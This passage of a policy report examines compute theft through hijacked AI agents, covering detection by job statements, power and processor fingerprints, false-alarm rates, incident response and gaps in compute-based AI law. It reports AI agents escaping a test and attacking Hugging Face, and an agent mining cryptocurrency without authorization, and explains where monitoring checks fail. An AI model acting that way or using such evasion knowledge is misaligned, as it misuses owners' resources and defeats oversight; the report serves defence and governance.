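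Reconciliation can therefore find computing that bypassed the scheduler, but it can't find jobs that the scheduler recorded under a legitimate user's name. Someone has to check whether those jobs match the purpose of the allocation.

A simple way to do this is to send each project a regular statement of its largest uses by program, person and agent. The project's leader would confirm that the work belonged to the project. Harvard FAS Research Computing already makes account holders responsible for monitoring their agents' use of the cluster and any costs. A statement would make that duty easier, and checking it would take a busy group perhaps half an hour a month.

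The statement depends on the owner's knowledge and honesty. The NSF researcher who passed off his bitcoin mining as research could have confirmed a statement just as easily, and an honest owner may approve an unfamiliar job by mistake. The control provides no protection if the owner asks the same agent to check the statement.

Mining hidden inside genuine jobs is harder to find. If a chemist's agent added a mining program to each simulation, every job on the statement would still be one the chemist had requested. The best clue might be the run time, if simulations that used to take ten hours began taking thirteen.

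Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest checking a program by comparing it with what the user or group normally runs, what the allocation is for, and the software the centre prohibits. All three comparisons require staff to know which program actually ran, and a job's name may not reveal this.

### Identifying programs from power, processors and files

Researchers have tried to identify programs from a machine's power use, from sensors and counters built into its processors, and from the program files. The results are promising, but most come from small or controlled tests.

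Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert used a single power sensor on a rack of 36 nodes at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory to record the power use of 12 scientific test programs, 50 times each. Two programs finished too quickly to be useful. Of the other ten, six scored above 0.85 on the F-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed programs and false identifications. The method recognised three of those six perfectly, but one of the weaker four only about 3 per cent of the time.

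Average accuracy fell when Copos and Peisert combined recordings to imitate several programs running on the same rack, as is normal on a shared cluster. The method worked best on compute-heavy programs, which matter most to an owner worried about theft. It can identify a program only if it has been trained on earlier recordings of that program.

GPUs also report their power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings, taken once a second from nine models of GPU, to classify workloads. On ordinary workloads, their classifier distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, missing 1.1 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work. This could be very useful for catching a climate simulation project that started training a language model, but much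 less useful on an AI cluster, where most users are supposed to be training models.

An external probe can measure power in much finer detail, taking millions of readings a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 1,610 recordings of the current drawn by a single GPU as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. The person checking owns the probe, so they don't have to trust software on the machine. But a university checking its own users can usually trust its own software, and may not want to install 1,000 probes on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs.

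*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) tests whether mining can be identified from hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor. The "HPC" in the title refers to these counters, not to high-performance computing, and the tests took place on two laptops. The researchers compared the mining of 11 cryptocurrencies with 11 ordinary tasks, including molecular simulation, video calls and a computer game, and made 50 recordings of each on each laptop. Their better classifier identified mining with 100 per cent accuracy on one laptop and 99.9 per cent on the other, and five-second recordings were enough for high accuracy.

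These are excellent results for telling mining from a video call, but they don't establish how well the method would work on a supercomputer. A profile made on one processor model was no use on another, so a centre would have to build separate profiles for each model it owns. Gangwal and colleagues left GPUs for future work.

Program files offer another way to identify software. Jakobsche and Ciorba computed a kind of fingerprint that changes only slightly when a program changes slightly, so a new version still resembles the old one. Using 5,333 files from 92 programs installed on a cluster at the University of Basel, they obtained an average F-score of 0.90.

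The method's ability to notice a program it has never seen matters more for detecting theft. It labelled 75 per cent of 852 such files as unknown. The published figures also imply that it wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the familiar files as unknown. All the files were scientific software that the centre had installed, and none was malicious.

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a similar method on real jobs at LUMI. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs between December 2024 and March 2025. The fingerprint of one program with an uninformative name exactly matched that of icon, a known climate code. The trial does not give an error rate, and it probably included no compute theft, because the users had volunteered to be monitored.

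Fingerprints expose less of a researcher's work than copies of the files would, but they also give staff less information. Much AI software runs through Python, and the program file has the same fingerprint whatever the user is doing, so SIREN also records which Python packages a job loads. Staff might infer from the packages that the job is training a model, but they could not tell whom the model is for.

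### False alarms

Even an accurate check can produce far more false alarms than staff can handle when theft is rare. Suppose a centre runs 5,000 jobs a day, one job a week is a theft, and the check wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest jobs. Staff would see about 350 false alarms for every theft:

5,000 jobs × 7 days × 0.01 = 350

Checking the false alarms would take 58 hours a week at ten minutes each, which is more than one person can do. Even if the check never missed a theft, an alarm would have less than a 0.3 per cent chance of being real.

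The Harvard cluster was far busier, with 7.1 million jobs in 26 days, or about 273,000 a day. The table shows weekly false alarms at both scales.

| Share of honest jobs flagged | 5,000 jobs a day | 273,000 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.5 | About 190 |
| 1% | 350 | About 19,100 |
| 3.06% (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,071 | About 58,400 |

The last row assumes that none of the honest jobs is AI training. Even a detector with a perfect score in a small test could raise many false alarms. Gangwal and colleagues had 550 recordings of ordinary tasks on each laptop, and zero errors in 550 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5 per cent. At the smaller centre, that rate would produce as many as 190 false alarms a week.

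Flagging only jobs that fail two checks greatly reduces false alarms if the checks' errors are unrelated. If each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of jobs, both would wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent, or 3.5 jobs a week at the smaller centre. More thefts would be missed, however, because if each check catches 90 per cent of them, only 81 per cent would set off both. In practice, the two checks would often wrongly flag the same jobs, because a researcher who switches to a new program changes both the program file and the power use.

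Staff can also check accounts instead of individual jobs. A weekly check of Harvard's 1,611 users that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce about 16 false alarms a week, though a theft might run for a week before anyone looked. The loss depends on how many GPUs are used and for how long, not on the number of jobs, so staff should start with the accounts that have the most unexplained GPU-hours.

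Agents make some old warning signs less useful. One NSF centre found the bitcoin mining after noticing odd activity on a weekend. At Harvard, agents issued commands at about 21 times the human rate and kept working through nights and weekends, so activity at those hours is now fairly normal.

### Stopping a suspected agent

When staff have good reason to suspect an agent, they should suspend it and its running and queued jobs before they work out exactly what happened. Otherwise the jobs could continue, as jobs did at Edinburgh in 2020. Since most alarms are false, it is better to pause jobs than to delete them where the scheduler allows it, so that an honest researcher loses an hour instead of a week's work.

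Staff need the authority to do this quickly. Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy* lets staff end offending jobs without warning, and the University of Arizona may immediately terminate autonomous workflows. UCT eResearch's *policies and service conditions* also list milder options, from guidance by support staff to a temporary suspension.

Stoll argues for watching an intruder before shutting them out, because acting at once can leave a centre unable to find out how far the intrusion went. Berkeley learned a great deal by watching for months. In compute theft, however, the owner pays for every hour of watching, and one more day in the cloud example would cost about $42,000. Watching is reasonable only if the loss is small or staff can reduce it first.

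Staff should next revoke the agent's credentials and every key it could read, including keys for cloud accounts and other centres, because an outsider may already have copied them. This is much easier if the owner keeps a list of what each agent can reach. A separate account for the agent is most useful at this step, because an owner who shares an account with the agent will be locked out too.

Staff should then copy the agent's logs before anyone restarts it or clears its workspace, because the planted instructions may not exist anywhere else. The copies should include the user's request, the agent's full conversation, the files and web pages it read, its commands and the scheduler's records of its jobs. Li warns that job accounting can't reconstruct the intended task afterwards unless the agent's software recorded it. The logs are also worth keeping for a long time. The Berkeley staff kept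 a detailed logbook and months later found clues to the intruder's origin in it.

Finally, the centre should warn other centres, starting with those where the user has accounts and any that may have installed the same poisoned package. Useful details include the affected account, the dates and the name of the package or file. It is easy to neglect sending such warnings. The Berkeley intruder made hundreds of attempts to log in to other computers, but only five of the sites that detected one got in touch, and Bath's early warning in 2020 was partly luck. The warning should not go through a channel the agent can read. At Berkeley the intruder searched the laboratory's email for signs that anyone had noticed him, so staff discussed the case by telephone.

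## What stolen compute means for AI rules based on compute

A hijacked agent's jobs appear in the records as its owner's work, which is a problem for regulators as well as owners. Laws that regulate AI models by their training compute, and export controls on AI chips, work only if someone knows who used the chips and how much computing they did.

### Why governments count compute

The best-known case for regulating AI through compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which suggests an analogy between compute and uranium. Developers need a great deal of compute to build the most advanced systems, and systems keep gaining abilities as developers use more of it. Compute is also unusually easy to control. Chips are physical objects that officials can identify, count and track, and a government can withhold them because only a few companies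 carry out key steps in making them. Officials can also measure a chip's speed and memory fairly objectively, unlike a research team's skill.

One weakness of the analogy with uranium is that compute can be stolen without removing any chips. The owner of uranium can weigh what is left to check for theft, but an inspector who counts chips learns who owns them, not who used them last month.

Compute thresholds apply to the number of operations used to train a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them a simple but imprecise way to identify models that might be dangerous. Regulators can then give those models more attention, including capability tests and incident monitoring.

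### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her main reason, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". It also lists ways to get a more capable model without a larger training run. A developer can let the model do more work on each answer, train a small model on the output of a large one, or train an existing model further (fine-tuning), which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training.

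Recent models support Hooker's argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that applies only from 10²⁶ operations doesn't treat such models as frontier models, however capable they are.

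A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶, which could strain regulators and burden developers who are no longer near the frontier. Both criticisms can be true because developers are using more compute and also getting more out of each operation.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute thresholds are not enough by themselves, calling them "one tool among many". They think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better, since regulators can use both. This is a good defence of compute thresholds as a first filter, but using them that way still requires an accurate count of the compute.

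More efficient training also makes theft more useful. If developers learn to build the same model with a tenth of the compute, a thief needs to steal only a tenth as many GPU-hours, while the legal threshold stays the same.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as a guideline | Applies since August 2025 |
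| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US export rule on remote access | Large-scale access for companies from certain countries | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
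| US customer checks for cloud providers | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | Proposed in January 2024 |
| Cloud Security Act | A cloud provider suspects misuse | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Export of an advanced AI chip | Bill introduced in May 2025 |

The lower European figure comes from European Commission guidelines. A model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide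 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and other later training, according to the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI.

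The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of some AI models as well as chips. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Whether theft could carry a developer past a threshold

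A developer could in principle train part of a model on stolen machines and cross a compute threshold without any regulator knowing. The table converts each threshold into H100 time and cost, using the earlier figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour and the market price of $2.95 per GPU-hour. The last column compares each threshold with the largest of the three hypothetical thefts, in which a thief took 5 per cent of a 10,000-GPU cluster for 30 days.

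| Threshold | H100-hours | Rental cost | H100s needed for 90 days | Thefts of 360,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 70,000 | $205,000 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | $20.5 million | 3,200 | 19 |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | $205 million | 32,000 | 190 |

A single theft could supply 10²³ FLOP. The research group in the first invented case lost 32 GPUs for two weeks, and a thief who kept them for about 90 days would have reached that amount. The higher thresholds are much harder to reach. Charles Parks took $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies, and at today's price that money would buy 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of 10²⁵.

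A developer might instead add stolen compute to a lawful training run. A run that had used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the developer's own machines would pass the 10²⁵ threshold if it added the 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP from the largest invented case. A regulator who inspected only those machines would find a total below the threshold.

Stealing compute would not change the developer's legal duties. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power that went into it and makes no exception for stolen compute. But it would be difficult to prove how much the developer used.

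But a developer in that position would have easier ways to avoid regulation than theft, which is a serious crime. It could stop 5 per cent short of the threshold and lose very little capability, or lie about its total. The Commission's guidelines also let developers estimate their training compute with an error of up to 30 per cent, far more than the share stolen in this example, so a low estimate might be enough to keep the developer under the threshold.

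Training one large model on scattered machines is also difficult. The machines have to combine their updates repeatedly, and in the simplest method they exchange an update as large as the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, the update is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes 0.4 seconds over a cluster's 400-gigabit link but 160 seconds over a one-gigabit internet connection, so GPUs at different sites would spend most of their time waiting.

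Methods that exchange updates less often make training across distant sites easier. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. The training used a trillion tokens and therefore about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of 10²⁵ FLOP. The owners of those machines took part willingly, whereas a thief could lose access to machines at any moment and would risk discovery at each site.

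Theft is therefore a realistic way to exceed the 10²³ guideline but a poor way to exceed the higher thresholds. The main exception would be a thief with months of access to thousands of GPUs in one building.

### Running a model on stolen machines

A thief who takes someone else's finished model, or downloads a free one, can skip the training. Running a model takes far less compute, so even a modest theft could support a lot of use. The thief in the research group's case took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is 0.15 per cent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token:

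1.5 × 10²² ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 75 billion tokens

If the thief used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as in training, they would still get 7.5 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens a step, that would be enough for more than seven runs of the 100,000-step criminal agent that Symantec found. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 100 gigabytes, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s, and the group's 32 stolen GPUs could run 16 copies at once.

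None of this compute counts towards a training threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra compute at run time could also make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it. The gains are limited because each method tends to plateau, and getting past the plateau takes researchers' time. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it.

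A law could also count run-time compute, but whether it covered a model would then depend on how each person used the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that the law could keep the 10²⁶ threshold for training and add a lower one for models that run with a lot of compute. Theft makes the lower threshold harder to enforce, since the developer may not know that someone is running a stolen copy at a university.

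Stolen compute is probably a bigger problem for rules about how people use AI than for rules about training it. The known thefts were large enough to run a capable model for weeks but too small to train a frontier model.

### When the thief uses a checked customer's account

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. If a foreign thief hijacks an AI agent at an American university and uses it to train such a model, the provider sees only the university running a training job. The provider can follow the rule and the government still won't learn who is training the model or that they are foreign.

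Stricter identity checks on new customers would have stopped few of the cloud thefts described earlier, because most of the thieves used other people's accounts. They could have helped against Parks, because a provider that properly checked the names on his accounts might have found that one person was behind them all. If identity checks block this method, some thieves will give up, but others may turn to stolen accounts.

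Providers that check customers only at the start could also verify them again before raising a GPU quota, or phone a named person when an account that has never used GPUs suddenly rents 200. These checks would stop many thieves who hold a copied key. They are less reliable against a hijacked agent, because the customer may assume that the agent needs the machines for real work and approve the request. The provider should therefore describe the job and ask the customer what it is for.

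The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A provider could base a report on what an account does as well as on who opened it, so the bill might expose some thefts that identity checks would miss. But the provider would have to suspect misuse first, and the bill would not require it to look for any.

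### Theft and the export rule on remote access

For years American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips but not their rental. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could still rent them in another country.

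The November 2026 rule narrows that gap. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

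Access counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, either in one data centre or across several that work as a unit.

Theft does get around this rule. The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge", and neither the supplier nor the data centre knows who is behind a hijacked agent. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage requiring data centres to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns or controls them. Even perfect due diligence would not reveal the thief, because the thief is not the customer.

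However, the advantage would be small for most thieves, because the rule allows a great deal of computing without a licence. A company that rented 760 H100s for a year would get 6.7 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 18 times the largest hypothetical theft. This rule would not stop the company, though other export restrictions could apply.

Buying chips has also become easier in some cases. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if they meet certain conditions, according to the Federal Register (2026).

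Diverted hardware may be a much larger leak than stolen computing time. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have been sent to China. If 1 per cent of the hardware was sent there, that share would have cost $120 million, more than 100 times the rental value of the largest hypothetical theft.

Theft would appeal more to someone who wants to hide what they are doing than to a company that just needs chips. Google suspects a China-linked group of running AI models in other organisations' cloud accounts, which would fit this pattern. Export controls were never likely to stop such a group, since it already breaks the law by entering the accounts. Because the rule depends on what data centres know, they may also have some reason not to look closely at unusual use, although export law treats deliberate ignorance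 as knowledge.

### Theft and the verification of a treaty

An international agreement to limit AI training would demand much more precise records. Suppose a country declares a site with 100,000 H100s, and inspectors can't account for 2 per cent of its computing over a year:

0.02 × 100,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 17.5 million GPU-hours ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is two and a half times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a quarter of California's. Yet the monthly reconciliation described earlier, for an invented cluster with an honest operator, left a gap of about 2 per cent. To rule out a hidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.8 per cent of the site's annual computing. If a cheat could combine the unexplained computing from ten such sites, inspectors would have to get the gap at each site below 0.08 per cent.

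A thief at this site might not face the difficulty of training on scattered machines. Two per cent of the site is 2,000 GPUs running all year, possibly in the same hall and on the same fast network. A meter on the site's electricity supply would need similar precision to detect the theft, since the hidden GPUs would draw only about 2 per cent of the power.

Inspectors could avoid relying entirely on the accounts by checking GPUs at random. If 2 per cent of the GPUs are always doing undeclared work, the chance that n random checks all miss it is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent after 150 checks. Reaching the same confidence for a run that used 0.2 per cent of the GPUs would take about 1,500 checks. Random inspection therefore looks more practical than perfect bookkeeping, provided inspectors can tell undeclared work from declared work in each check.

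Hijacked agents weaken that condition. If an agent submits an outsider's training job at a site that openly trains models, the job runs under a valid account and looks like the site's other jobs. An inspector might be able to tell from the power and processor readings described earlier that a GPU is training a model, but not who the training is for.

Theft also makes it harder to tell who is responsible when inspectors find an undeclared run. A government that broke the agreement could blame an intruder or a hijacked agent, and a government whose compute was stolen might appear to have cheated. A treaty could reduce this ambiguity by requiring operators to report thefts promptly and preserve any hijacked agent's logs. An operator who reported a theft before inspectors arrived would be much more believable than one who first mentioned it during the inspection.

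Treaty inspectors also face a harder problem than an ordinary owner, because the operator may be hiding the work. It could alter the job records, the power readings and the explanation of the gap. Better accounting would expose more thefts by outsiders, but inspectors would still need measurements that the operator can't change.

### Who has to report stolen compute

Under each law in the table below, an organisation has to report compute theft only if the theft meets that law's test for a serious incident.

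| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | When compute theft would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Almost never |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier AI developers | A new office in New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | Almost never |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | If the model is involved and serious harm follows |
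| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud providers, data centres and other important organisations | The national authority or cyber response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | If it causes severe disruption or financial loss |
| US stock market rules of 2023 | Listed companies | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after judging it material | If it would matter to investors |

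SB 53 sets a high bar for treating compute theft as a critical safety incident. It recognises four kinds of incident, and two of them require someone to die or be injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident. The law mentions theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. But at $2.95 an hour, a model would have to steal about 340 million H100-hours to reach $1 billion in computing value alone, enough for almost five training runs at the law's compute threshold.

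The remaining kind of incident is one in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that mined cryptocurrency without authorization during training, as ROME did, might qualify if it were a frontier model and had hidden what it was doing. A hijacked agent at a university would probably not qualify, because it would be deceiving its user rather than its developer. SB 53 does not require the university to report incidents, though any member of the public may.

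California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet that threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

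The state has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's title page cites laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

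New York will give developers less time to report, 72 hours, but its definition of an incident is close to California's. Under both laws, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have more specific deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. That could cover an intruder who used a developer's cluster to copy or run its model, but probably not one who mined cryptocurrency on a few of its GPUs.

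General cybersecurity law is more likely to apply. Under the EU rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if it could cost the provider more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The largest invented theft, at $1.06 million, would meet that test if the provider bore the loss. The research group's loss of $31,700 would meet it only for a provider with an annual turnover below about $630,000. If the customer pays the bill, as usually happens with a stolen cloud account, the provider may have lost nothing. A university's duties vary by country because each EU member state decides whether the directive covers its educational institutions.

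In the United States, CISA proposed a rule in 2024 that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Data-protection law can also apply when an intruder reaches personal information. Neither depends on how many GPU-hours the thief took, so an operator could comply with both without reporting the figure AI regulators need.

### Proposals that would close the gaps

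The clearest gap is that nobody has to report a large theft of AI compute to anyone who oversees AI. Lawmakers could require owners of AI clusters to report any theft above 10²³ FLOP, or about 70,000 H100-hours. Only the largest of the three hypothetical thefts would qualify, since the other two took 10,752 and 3,072 GPU-hours. Few owners would ever have to file a report, and each report would cover a loss of more than $200,000.

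A threshold like this would miss many small thefts with a common cause. In the earlier example of one poisoned package and 100 research groups, no group would have to report its loss, although the total would be about 15 times the threshold. A confidential channel for smaller incidents would help, especially if it collected the package name and dates. Owners who fear bad publicity or questions from their funders may hesitate to use it, so participation would probably be patchy.

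New York could move faster than California. Its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it may be able to require frontier developers to report compute theft without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those recommendations don't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would probably have to change that itself. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

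The department's review could also improve the compute threshold. SB 53 directs it to favour definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. A developer's own compute total does not meet that standard, but one that matched its cloud bills, job records and power use would come much closer. Heim and Koessler suggest further research on what information regulators need for enforcement.

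Chip location checks would do little about compute theft. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, which could expose smuggling. But a thief who works through a hijacked agent never moves the chip, so a location check would correctly show it in its owner's data centre.

The Cloud Security Act would help more if it explicitly covered theft and specified that reports should include the affected account, the number and type of GPUs, the dates, and whether the job appeared to be training or running a model. If agents had separate accounts, providers could also report whether a person or an agent had started the job.

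Shorter reporting deadlines would make less difference than faster detection. If a theft runs for 30 days before anyone notices, the regulator may not hear about it until day 45 under a 15-day deadline, or day 33 under a 72-hour deadline. In both cases the thief already has all 360,000 GPU-hours. If the owner noticed on day 3 and stopped the theft at once, the thief would get 36,000 GPU-hours, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below every threshold in force.
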